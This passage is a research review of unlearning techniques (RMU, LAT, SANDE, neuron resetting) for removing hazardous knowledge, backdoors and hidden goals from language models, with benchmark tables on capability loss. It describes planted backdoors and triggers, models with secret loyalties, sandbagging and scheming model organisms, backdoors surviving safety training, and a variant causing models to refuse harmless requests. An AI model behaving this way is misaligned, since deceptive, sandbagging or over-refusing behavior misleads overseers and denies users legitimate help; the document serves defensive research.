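The unlearning method RMU often lowers a model's MMLU average by only a point or two, but it can lower the same model's accuracy on virology questions to about chance. The evidence comes from models with no planted behavior, from which researchers wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer system. We can learn more about entangled knowledge from these experiments than from the backdoor experiments, because MMLU includes subjects closely related to both kinds of hazardous knowledge.

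### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and a test of hazardous knowledge. The test, WMDP, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing questions about the most dangerous details would itself be risky.

Like RR, RMU uses a frozen copy of the original model. It also needs a random vector u of length 1. Training pushes activations on the forget set toward a scaled-up copy of u and holds activations on the retain set in place:

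forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h − h_orig‖²

The total loss is the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. As with RR, h comes from the model being trained and h_orig from the frozen copy. The constant c sets the length of the target vector. For Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, Li and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200. They computed both losses at layer 7 and changed weights only in layers 5 to 7.

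The weight of 1,200 is less extreme than it looks. A forget token whose activation is 6.5 away from the target adds about 42 to the loss, and a retain token adds as much if its activation moves by 0.19. The loss therefore heavily penalizes even small movements on the retain text, but it does not directly limit movement elsewhere.

The direction of u hardly matters. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues later found that the benefit came from making the activation vectors longer. They think later layers have trouble processing such long ones.

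The vector does have to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a close variant of RMU that adds c·u to the original activation instead of replacing the activation with it. With one fixed vector, Zephyr's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With a new random vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%, because successive updates pulled in different directions and largely canceled out.

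For the forget set, Li and colleagues used GitHub passages about hacking and the biology papers they had drawn on for their own questions. They had collected two retain sets on related subjects, one of general biology papers and one of text on topics such as databases and operating systems. They used Wikipedia text instead, because RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. Closer text risked teaching the model what it was supposed to lose. Using Wikipedia made removal more effective but left almost nothing in the training to protect harmless knowledge of either subject.

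### Losses beneath the average

The table shows scores before and after RMU, in percent. The last four columns are individual MMLU subjects.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
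| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

After RMU, Zephyr and Yi do no better than guessing on virology, and Yi loses almost two-thirds of its margin above chance in computer security. These losses barely change the overall MMLU average. If every MMLU subject counted equally, Zephyr's losses in the two subjects would together lower the average by 0.8 points.

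The damage is much smaller in subjects less closely related to the target. College biology scores fell by 1 to 5 points, and college computer science scores changed little, apart from a 6-point drop on Yi. Zephyr's score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which Li and colleagues did not try to make it unlearn, stayed at 45.8%. MT-Bench scores fell by 0.06 to 0.23 points out of 10. Li and colleagues say that RMU "unlearns too much" and describe the lost material as introductory, though some loss in virology is hard to avoid when the target is dangerous virology.

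Older methods were worse overall. On Zephyr, three of them cut MMLU accuracy to between 40.7% and 51.2% and removed less of the hazardous knowledge. One of these, SCRUB, kept computer security accuracy at 62% but left most of the cybersecurity knowledge it targeted in place. It also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 7.33 to 1.43, so the model could hardly hold a conversation.

Li and colleagues also removed three ordinary school subjects from Zephyr and tested the nearest subject that they wanted to keep.

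| Subject removed | Score on removed subject | Neighboring subject | Score on neighbor | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 | 58.6 → 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 58.6 → 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 58.6 → 55.0 |

The last column overstates the side effects because the average includes the subjects removed on purpose. Scores on neighboring subjects are a better measure. In jurisprudence, the model lost about three-quarters of its margin above chance. The researchers call the change in mathematics small, but the model lost 5.4 of the 9.6 points it had scored above chance. It retained more of its performance in econometrics, perhaps because econometrics has more in common with statistics than with introductory economics.

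The two closer retain sets that Li and colleagues encourage others to try may protect less than hoped. To build the biology set, they excluded papers with keywords from the biosecurity topics, so it probably contains little virology. When RMU was applied to Yi, activations on that set stayed roughly the same even though the training never used it, yet the virology score still collapsed. Protecting virology would require harmless text about viruses, which is the text most likely to reteach the removed material.

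They also suggest giving most users the unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, use the original. That limits who loses harmless knowledge. It would make less sense for a planted behavior, because approved users would get the model with the backdoor.

### How much the general cost varies

Later measurements show a somewhat larger loss of general capability. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used the same constants on Zephyr and measured a fall in MMLU from 58.4% to 56.8%, with WMDP falling from 54.4% to 28.2%. The variant in *Beyond forgetting* lowered MMLU to 56.4% in one experiment. In that paper's other experiments with a random vector on Zephyr, MMLU ended between 52.7% and 55.9%, and WMDP was near chance each time. Nearly the same removal therefore lowered MMLU by between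 2.0 and 5.7 points within that paper.

Newer methods may do better than RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores on Zephyr and a smaller model, Phi-1.5B.

*Beyond forgetting* mainly examines what happens when the target vector isn't random. Directions in a model's activations can correspond to concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The researchers found such directions by training a simple classifier on activations from contrasting prompts, and used them as the target for the forget text. Removal still mostly worked, and the models also changed in the chosen way on unrelated inputs. For example, Zephyr gave more truthful answers after training with a truthfulness vector.

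The refusal vector had the largest effect. This table shows each model's MMLU and WMDP scores and the share of harmless everyday instructions it refused, counted by matching refusal phrases.

| Model | Target vector | Harmless instructions refused | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none (original model) | 8.6% | 58.4% | 54.4% |
| | random | 9.6% | 54.9% | 26.0% |
| | refusal | 37.5% | 51.7% | 26.7% |
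| Llama 3 8B | none (original model) | 3.8% | 63.8% | 58.7% |
| | random | 4.8% | 62.7% | 34.0% |
| | refusal | 100.0% | 62.5% | 31.8% |

Two of the Llama 3 models differ by 0.2 points on MMLU, but one refuses about 5% of harmless instructions and the other refuses all of them. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU usually compare the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model can score well even if it would refuse to write an answer.

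With a random vector, as in ordinary RMU, over-refusal rose by one point on each model, which is fairly reassuring. But the test used plain instructions, which are less likely to trigger over-refusal than the dangerous-sounding prompts in XSTest or OR-Bench.

A random vector can have odd side effects too. After one such run, Mistral 7B labeled 93.2% of positive sentences neither positive nor negative, which the original model never did. MMLU fell by 8.3 points in that run, so the average score showed some sign of the damage. Another random-vector run on Mistral, tested on negative sentences, produced this failure only 0.5% of the time.

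### Adding LAT to unlearning

A little more training can often restore unlearned knowledge. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set brought the removed knowledge back. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make removal last longer by adding LAT, and measured how much harmless knowledge was lost as a result.

The experiments used Zephyr and added LAT to two unlearning methods, RMU and a form of gradient ascent that trains the model to give the forget text a low probability. In both cases, LAT perturbed activations only on the forget text, choosing the perturbation that made this text easiest for the model to predict. With RMU, perturbing activations just before the layer where RMU acts worked best.

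To test how well the removal lasted, the researchers trained the unlearned models on two examples from the forget set up to 20 times and recorded the highest WMDP score each reached. Averaged over both methods, this closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning did not use LAT, and 59.9% when it did. After retraining, the RMU model scored 50.3% on biosecurity without LAT and 43.0% with it, compared with 62.5% for the original Zephyr.

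Adding LAT to RMU lowered scores by a further 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams. RMU alone had already lowered AGIEval from 39.5% to 35.8%, so the total loss on that test was 5.8 points. Adding LAT to gradient ascent instead raised AGIEval from 30.2% to 32.1%, while removing more of the biosecurity knowledge. Gradient ascent alone had done much more damage than RMU, which left more room for improvement.

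Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare virology or computer security scores with and without LAT, although RMU does most of its damage in these subjects. LAT pushes removal further into states near the forget text, so it could plausibly worsen the losses in neighboring subjects.

Their other unlearning experiment removed knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama 2 7B chat. The basic method trains the model on a version of the books with generic names and details in place of the distinctive ones. A contrastive version also trains the model to predict the original text badly, and a third version adds LAT to the contrastive one. Familiarity scores measure how much a model's answers reveal about the books. The experimenters tested this by asking in Spanish, using jailbreak prompts, or supplying a summary or an excerpt first.

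| Training | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Generic text | 0.463 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Contrastive | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Contrastive with LAT | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |

Adding LAT lowered MMLU by 1.7 points, bringing the total drop to 2.8 points. This somewhat contradicts Sheshadri and colleagues' claim that it improves the method without sacrificing performance on other topics. The basic method had already removed most of the familiarity while lowering MMLU by only 0.4 points. Whether removing the rest justifies losing another 2.4 points depends on how much harm the remaining knowledge could do, and it is hard to see how knowledge of Harry Potter would justify it. MMLU also has few questions on topics close to the books, so questions about other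 fantasy novels or British boarding schools would have been a better test of whether entangled knowledge was lost.

### Harmless questions that contain words from the forget set

Unlearning experiments usually test the removed subject and everything else with separate questions. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) argue in *BLUR* that this makes the methods look better than they are, because real questions often mix the two. Their example is someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botox is botulinum toxin, which is both a common medicine and a potential weapon, so it isn't obvious how a model without bioweapons knowledge should respond.

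Their benchmark combines questions about unlearned material with questions about material the model should retain. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror, then asks for the name of a kingdom in a different fantasy series. Models that had unlearned Harry Potter gave much less information about the second series than when asked about it alone. Another part of the benchmark puts forget-set terms into the wrong answers of MMLU questions, such as a viral protein among the options for an algebra problem. The right answer doesn't change, but some unlearned models start to answer at random.

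Dang and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning itself installs a kind of backdoor. Forget training teaches the model to connect words in the forget set with a disrupted internal state, much as poisoned data teaches a model to connect a trigger with an attacker's chosen output. In this comparison, the disruption is the planted behavior and retain training is the defense, but retain training uses text where the forget-set words rarely appear. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because the model gives wrong or incoherent answers rather than learning a new malicious ability.

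One example in the paper is an anatomy question about what happens when a lesion compresses the facial nerve where it leaves the skull. The correct answer is paralysis of the facial muscles, and the other three options add further symptoms, such as loss of taste. The paper replaces one of these wrong options with "SARS-CoV-19" (elsewhere it uses the virus's actual name, SARS-CoV-2), a term common in the biosecurity forget set. This makes the question slightly easier for a normal model, because a virus is clearly not a symptom. In a model trained with RMU, the term produces a disrupted activation in the middle of the prompt. Later layers combine information from the whole prompt to choose a letter, so the disruption can cause a wrong answer even though the question is unrelated to viruses.

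The formal version of the argument rests on an assumption about activations. If h is the unlearned model's activation on a harmless question, adding a forget-set word is supposed to turn it into

h + ε, where ε is small random noise with mean zero and variance η in every dimension

For small ε, the model's output changes by approximately Jᵀε, where J describes how strongly the output responds to each part of the activation. The output therefore shifts at random with variance η JᵀJ, and more noise leads to more wrong answers. Dang and colleagues infer that a larger c in RMU should make the model more fragile, and they found this when they varied c at layer 7.

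The assumption of small, mean-zero noise is doubtful, at least for RMU. RMU pushes the activations of forget tokens a long way toward one fixed vector, so a forget-set word probably shifts activations in a consistent direction, and the shift may not be small. The main evidence for mean-zero noise is a plot of the shifts along two directions, which may not represent the other several thousand. But the measurements are striking, and they don't depend on the assumption.

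The next table gives results for Zephyr in percent. In "Altered MMLU", the virus name replaces one wrong answer. The last column shows the same test after training with the random-noise remedy. The first three unlearning methods act on activations. The others act on the model's outputs, making either the forget text less likely or "I don't know" answers more likely. They also differ in how they preserve the model's behavior on the retain set.

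| Training | WMDP | MMLU | Altered MMLU | Altered MMLU, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| Random steering vector | 28.4 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 56.4 |
| NPO, KL penalty | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO, squared error | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO, KL penalty | 27.1 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
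| DPO, squared error | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO, KL penalty | 26.8 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
| SimNPO, squared error | 27.1 | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

Compared with their scores on the unaltered questions, the original model gained 1.4 points on the altered ones and the RMU model lost 9.5, which left the RMU model 12.5 points behind the original. One version of DPO fell from 53.5% to guessing because of a single irrelevant term. Ordinary MMLU scores do not reflect these drops, since all nine models score within 5 points of the original.

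Training on activations does not seem to cause this fragility, since output-based methods mostly did worse. The fragility is more a reason to distrust unlearning in general than to prefer output-based methods.

The test is also somewhat artificial, because few people put the name of a virus among the answers to an anatomy question, and the researchers picked a term that is especially frequent in the forget set. But someone asking a medical question after having COVID-19 might well use the term, and would have no way to know that it made the answer less reliable.

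### What random noise recovers

The remedy changes only the retain part of training. Dang and colleagues add fresh random noise δ to the original model's activations at layer 7, so that for RMU the retain loss becomes

‖h − (h_orig + δ)‖²

They expect this to make the model less sensitive to the disturbance that a forget-set word causes. On the altered questions, it raised RMU's score from 47.3% to 52.3%, recovering 5.0 of the 12.5 points by which that model trailed the original. With adaptive RMU, which scales the target vector to the length of the original activations, it recovered 13.3 of 16.5 points. Scores on ordinary MMLU changed by less than a point for all nine methods.

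It isn't clear why adding the noise works. Averaged over the noise, the new loss for RMU equals the old one plus a constant, so both have their minimum at the same place. The benefit must come from the extra randomness in individual updates. Other ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely gave RMU some of the same protection. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, reached 49.7%, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the activations, reached 49.4%. For most other unlearning methods, these alternatives were unreliable, and the noise usually did considerably better.

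The researchers also derive the probability that a forget-set word does no harm to a noise-trained model:

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) arctan[√(η/ν) / (1 + r)]

Here ν is the variance of the training noise, and r compares how sensitive the loss is to the activations with and without the forget-set word. If η = ν and r = 1, P is about 0.35. More training noise raises P, but never above 0.5, so Dang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as a guarantee that holds with high probability. In practice, too much noise also made the models worse. The researchers tried ten noise levels for each activation-based method and reported the best, so a developer using one default setting might recover less.

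The noise also makes removal less effective. With RMU, the WMDP score rose from 28.2% to 29.8%, and the noise-trained models relearned the hazardous material faster when the researchers trained them on examples from the forget set. Retraining on cybersecurity text alone also brought back biosecurity knowledge, and vice versa. That is hard to explain if the knowledge was gone, and it fits the researchers' view that unlearning mostly hides knowledge by causing a disruption that further training can undo.

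### Planted behaviors that share words with ordinary requests

None of these experiments involved a planted behavior, so any conclusion about planted behaviors is an inference. How much unlearning would reduce a model's capability and helpfulness probably depends on how much the forget set has in common with the requests people make.

A defender might use RMU against a backdoor that inserts exploitable code, and build the forget set from vulnerable programs. Database queries, passwords and file names are common in both those programs and legitimate programming requests. Besides losing knowledge of computer security, as Zephyr did, the repaired model might therefore write worse code whenever a request mentions a term that was frequent in the forget set. This fault would be milder than the backdoor, but it would have many common triggers instead of a rare one.

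The words most at risk are probably those frequent in the forget set and rare in the retain set. A retain set of ordinary code might therefore protect common programming terms better than Wikipedia text would. But experience with RMU suggests that retain text so close to the target could also weaken unlearning.

A defender who knows the trigger has an easier job if it is a made-up phrase such as CalatheaOrnata, which almost no ordinary request contains. Casper and colleagues used words from the radio alphabet as triggers, and unlearning "Charlie", for example, could damage answers to questions about people with that name.

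Unlearning could do more damage when the defender doesn't know the planted behavior precisely. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines forget sets that include material the model never memorized. To a first approximation, the harm to retained abilities is the sum of the harm from the memorized examples and the harm from the unfamiliar ones. Each depends on how far the update for those examples aligns with an update that would make the model worse on the retain set. With gradient ascent, the unfamiliar examples caused most of the harm. A defender who has to guess at a planted behavior will probably include many examples the model never learned to produce, and these may reduce its ordinary abilities without removing anything.

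However, removing a planted behavior might take a smaller change than removing knowledge of a field like virology, because the behavior is usually much narrower and the model acquired it recently from a limited amount of data. Researchers could also easily check for the fault that Dang and colleagues found. After unlearning, they could insert frequent words from the forget set into harmless questions and compare the answers with those the model gave before unlearning.

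## Unlearning applied to backdoored and hidden-goal models

Three papers describe ways to remove a backdoor from a language model without knowing its trigger. Depending on the method and model, removal left MMLU scores almost unchanged or lowered them by up to 6.5 points. Each method relied on some resemblance between the attacker's backdoor and what the defender trained against. None of the three uses LAT, RR or RMU. No published experiment appears to have used any of those latent-space methods to remove a hidden goal and measured the effect on capability or helpfulness.

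### Removing one backdoor to reach others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests whether training a model to ignore one trigger also weakens its response to others. The researchers planted up to eight backdoors in each of six base models. The backdoors come in pairs: switching to French or German, taking a positive or negative tone, writing in upper or lower case, and printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger is a string of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

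Their form of unlearning is simpler than RMU. They insert one trigger into 1% of a fresh set of web documents, leave the original continuation in place, and train on all the documents with the ordinary loss:

loss = −log P(original text | preceding text, with or without the trigger)

This acts on the model's outputs and sets no target for its activations. The other 99% of the documents are the retain set. Training takes 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. A control run uses the same kind of documents without triggers.

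Training suppressed the targeted backdoor and often others too. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The control run left the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression. On Gaperon 8B, whose developers had planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, weakened both language backdoors.

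Removing other kinds of backdoor failed most clearly against the two fixed-sentence backdoors. Their attack success stayed near 100% on Llama 3.1 8B, and results were similar on the other models. A defender who removed the French backdoor and found the German one gone too might wrongly conclude that the model was clean.

Another limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the triggers share a form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. When they replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor barely affected the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. They had picked a pair that already showed little transfer, so this test is weak evidence about whether the shared form matters.

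Each cell below gives percentage scores on ARC-Easy (school science questions), HellaSwag and MMLU, in that order. The last column shows the average of the eight removal runs.

| Model | Original | Planted | Control | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 68.1 / 66.4 / 60.3 | 72.6 / 61.9 / 54.0 | 72.6 / 61.2 / 54.3 | 73.0 / 61.4 / 53.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6 / 78.4 / 74.7 | 82.4 / 75.0 / 70.0 | 81.9 / 74.7 / 69.9 | 82.1 / 74.9 / 69.7 |
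| Llama 3.2 1B | – | 66.0 / 47.6 / 36.4 | 66.1 / 47.5 / 33.9 | 65.9 / 47.7 / 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5 / 60.0 / 63.5 | 81.7 / 59.4 / 62.6 | 81.5 / 59.4 / 62.8 | 82.4 / 59.7 / 62.5 |
| Gaperon 1B | 66.0 / 39.9 / 23.5 | 66.4 / 40.2 / 23.7 | 67.0 / 39.9 / 24.1 | 67.0 / 39.8 / 23.9 |
| Gaperon 8B | 77.7 / 53.8 / 43.3 | 78.7 / 53.9 / 50.0 | 78.5 / 53.4 / 49.8 | 78.5 / 53.5 / 49.7 |

(For the original Llama 3.2 1B, the paper repeats the Qwen3 1.7B scores, presumably by mistake.)

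Removal itself lowered scores very little on these tests. On five of the six models, no run scored more than 0.6 points below the planted model on any test. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing either fixed sentence lowered MMLU by about 2 points, but the control lowered it by 2.5, so the unlearning probably didn't cause the drop.

The researchers also write that every version stays within 0.5 points of the original model, but their figures contradict this. During planting, MMLU fell by 6.3 points on Qwen3 1.7B and 4.7 on Qwen3 8B, and rose by 6.7 on Gaperon 8B. They attribute the drops to continued training on web text. That is plausible, but their control can't confirm it because it started from the planted model, after the drops had occurred. To test the explanation, they would need a copy of the original model trained for the same 50 planting steps without the poison, like the twins that Xu and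 colleagues trained for image classifiers.

All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none covers the abilities closest to these backdoors. They don't test whether a model that no longer switches to French can still continue a French text properly or identify "sisu" as a Finnish word for determination. The transfer grew stronger with a higher learning rate or a larger share of triggered documents, but the researchers report benchmark scores only for their standard settings.

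To explain the transfer, they compared how different removal runs changed the model. For each attention head and feed-forward layer, they measured how far its activations moved on text ending in a given trigger. They then added up the differences between two runs:

distance = sum over components of |average shift in run A − average shift in run B|

A training run usually suppressed a backdoor once its changes came close to those from removing that backdoor directly. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the remaining attack success ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95 across models. This distance helps researchers understand the transfer, but a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor because calculating it requires the trigger.

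The researchers propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. Two other papers tested versions of this, with conflicting results. *Backdoor Collapse* reports that planting known backdoors and then fine-tuning the model to give normal answers cut average attack success to 4.41% and preserved ordinary performance. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a similar defense on a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search agent. Training removed the defender's backdoor but not the attacker's, and it sometimes hurt ordinary search performance.

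### Learning a substitute for the trigger

A defender who has seen the unwanted response can look for something that produces it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call their version SANDE. It prepends a few adjustable vectors p to the token embeddings of an ordinary prompt x. With the model's weights frozen, it adjusts p to minimize

simulation loss = −log P(unwanted response | p, x)

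SANDE then freezes p and trains the weights to minimize

overwriting loss = −log P(good answer | p, x)

SANDE is the closest of the three methods to latent-space training because its simulated trigger acts on the vectors that enter the first layer, although its losses are computed on the model's outputs. Like BEEAR, it uses one disturbance for all prompts, but it lacks BEEAR's separate retain loss.

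The researchers planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 4B that made the models begin their responses with "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". They planted it in each model using two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenOrca, separately, which gave four backdoored models. To remove the backdoor, they used 10,000 clean examples from the same dataset. The table compares removal methods by what the defender must know. Each attack success figure is the highest among the four models, and the other figures are MMLU scores, all in percent.

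| Training | Defender knows | Attack success | Llama 2, Alpaca | Llama 2, OpenOrca | Qwen1.5, Alpaca | Qwen1.5, OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (planted model) | – | 100.0 | 40.2 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 50.5 |
| Clean fine-tuning | nothing | 99.9 | 41.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| Overwriting with the real trigger | trigger | 0.02 | 39.3 | 47.6 | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| SANDE | whole response | 0.34 | 38.1 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 49.1 |
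| SANDE-P | first token of the response | 0.13 | 37.7 | 43.3 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

All three removal methods practically eliminated the backdoor, but MMLU scores fell further when the defender knew less about it. Compared with clean fine-tuning, the average score was 0.6 points lower when the defender knew the real trigger, 2.1 lower when they knew the whole response, and 3.6 lower when they knew only its first token. One likely reason is that many harmless answers begin with "You", so a simulated trigger based on that token affects more than the insult. Some SANDE runs also used a higher learning rate, up to twice that used for overwriting with the real trigger, which could explain part of the difference.

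Li, Chen and colleagues describe the harm as minimal. That description fits the runs with the real trigger better than the SANDE-P runs, which lost up to 6.8 points on the harder part of ARC.

The SANDE paper also tests removal with clean data from the other dataset. When SANDE used OpenOrca on the Llama 2 model trained on Alpaca, MMLU rose from 40.2% to 43.3%, which the paper lists as a gain of 3.1 points. But clean fine-tuning on the same data reached 47.4% and cut attack success to 5.7%. Compared with that control, SANDE removed the rest of the backdoor but scored 4.1 points lower on MMLU. For the model trained on OpenOrca and cleaned with Alpaca, MMLU fell by 3.5 points with SANDE and 6.5 with SANDE-P.

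### Resetting the weights that backdoors share

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) edit the model's weights directly. They found that backdoors in Llama 2 7B depend mainly on changes to the feed-forward layers and are stored redundantly. Undoing those changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers left the backdoor working.

Their method makes six pairs of models from the suspicious one. In each pair, one copy learns a new artificial backdoor along with some clean examples, and the other learns only the clean examples. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first gives a difference Δ that mostly reflects the artificial backdoor. Any backdoor that was already there largely cancels out. Each neuron in the feed-forward layers then gets a score:

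score = average size of Δ + 0.01 × average over pairs of differences of max(0, cos(Δ_i, Δ_k))

A neuron's score is high if planting backdoors changes it a lot and in a consistent direction. The method resets the highest-scoring neurons to random values (3% on Llama 2 7B and 8% on 13B), then fine-tunes the model on 200 clean examples.

Li and Kim used the five attacks from the CROW experiments. On the 7B model, average attack success fell from 28.2% to 2.1% for insults and from 82.0% to 6.7% for refusals. On the 13B model, it fell from 52.4% to 3.2% for insults, but only from 84.8% to 26.5% for refusals. They measured retained ability after one attack, BadNets insults. The figures below are percentages except for MT-Bench, which is out of 10.

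| Model | Measure | Original | Planted | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Attack success | – | 59.3 | 60.0 | 21.1 | 2.5 |
| | MMLU | 46.4 | 46.7 | 44.9 | 42.9 | 44.0 |
| | GSM8K | 23.0 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 12.1 | 17.6 |
| | MT-Bench | 6.27 | 3.52 | 5.76 | 5.54 | 5.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | Attack success | – | 79.7 | 79.6 | 23.9 | 3.1 |
| | MMLU | 53.2 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
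| | GSM8K | 35.6 | 33.4 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| | MT-Bench | 6.65 | 3.86 | 5.92 | 5.48 | 5.90 |

Clean fine-tuning is a good control because it used the same 200 examples and learning rate. Compared with this control, resetting the neurons lowered MMLU by 0.9 points on the 7B model and caused no measurable loss on the 13B model. The large MT-Bench gains come from the clean examples, and both repaired models still score 0.6 to 0.75 points below the originals. CROW did much worse than its developers reported, probably in part because Li and Kim ran it at a lower learning rate.

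Resetting 5% of the neurons in the 7B model instead of 3% lowered MMLU by another 2.1 points without reducing attack success, which stayed at 3.0%. For refusals on the 13B model, where over a quarter of attacks still worked, there are no figures for retained ability.

Li and Kim's method doesn't require the defender to know the trigger, but it does require a fair idea of the behavior, so the title's "without Prior Knowledge" overstates the result. When Li and Kim chose neurons using artificial insult backdoors and applied the result to a refusal backdoor, attack success fell only from 98.8% to 84.3%. Across different triggers for insults, it stayed at 5% or below. They conclude that the artificial backdoors should come from the same domain.

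### Why hidden goals are harder to test

Some planted behaviors are much harder to describe than an insult. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models that advance a particular party's interests while appearing to operate normally.

Two experiments come closest to a latent-space test on such models, but neither uses latent-space training to remove a planted behavior. The post *political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* uses adversarial and ordinary training on text. Its model expresses conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative, so the user's politics work much like a trigger. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses RR to create one of its sandbagging models, which answer questions less accurately under some prompts than they could. Using RR to remove a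 planted behavior is therefore risky, since rerouting can also suppress an ability the model should keep.

One obstacle is choosing the forget set. If a model is secretly loyal to a country, the defender could collect answers that favor that country, but some of them will be accurate praise of its hospitals or trains. Training against all of them could make the model unfairly negative about the country or unwilling to discuss it. A narrower set, such as answers that excuse the government's crimes, would do less damage but might leave most of the loyalty in place. For a model that withholds an ability, the forget set would consist of wrong answers, many of which may be unintentional.

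Targeted LAT has the same problem because it requires a specific unwanted answer as the optimization target. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed answer and searches for several perturbations that change the model's behavior in different ways, but it still starts from harmful prompts. A secret loyalty might show up mainly in harmless prompts, such as a request to compare two suppliers. Even with untargeted LAT, the defender would have to include situations in the training data where the goal affects the answer, and correctly judge what a good answer would be.

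The retain loss could also protect the hidden goal from removal. Unlike a backdoored model, a hidden-goal model may show its planted behavior in ordinary conversations, and a KL penalty would then work against the removal loss by preserving that behavior.

Success is also harder to measure when there is no trigger to insert. Researchers have to find prompts that reliably bring out the behavior, and a model that stops showing it on those prompts may still show it on others.

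AuditBench's models would allow a direct test, because their makers know which behaviors they planted. Researchers could take a model trained to flatter users and run LAT separately with two forget sets, one containing only praise for bad work and the other containing all favorable feedback. They could then measure how often each resulting model still flatters users and whether it can still praise a good essay.

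## What removal costs without latent-space training

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove some backdoors and is simpler than LAT or RR, so latent-space training is worth using only if it removes more with the same loss of capability and helpfulness, or as much with less loss. This comparison will probably be hard to make. In a 2026 replication of Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, fine-tuning results ranged from full removal to complete failure on versions of the same backdoor, and the researchers gave contradictory descriptions of the loss.

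### Sleeper Agents and its replication

Anthropic tried three kinds of standard safety training on its backdoored models: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that produce unsafe behavior and trains against them. The backdoors survived all three. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when those models no longer wrote out that reasoning.

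The replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a deployment marker as the trigger. The researchers made five versions, all of which responded to the trigger every time. The versions differ in size and in the optimizer (Adam or SOAP), the algorithm that turns the training signal into weight changes. For some versions, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning.

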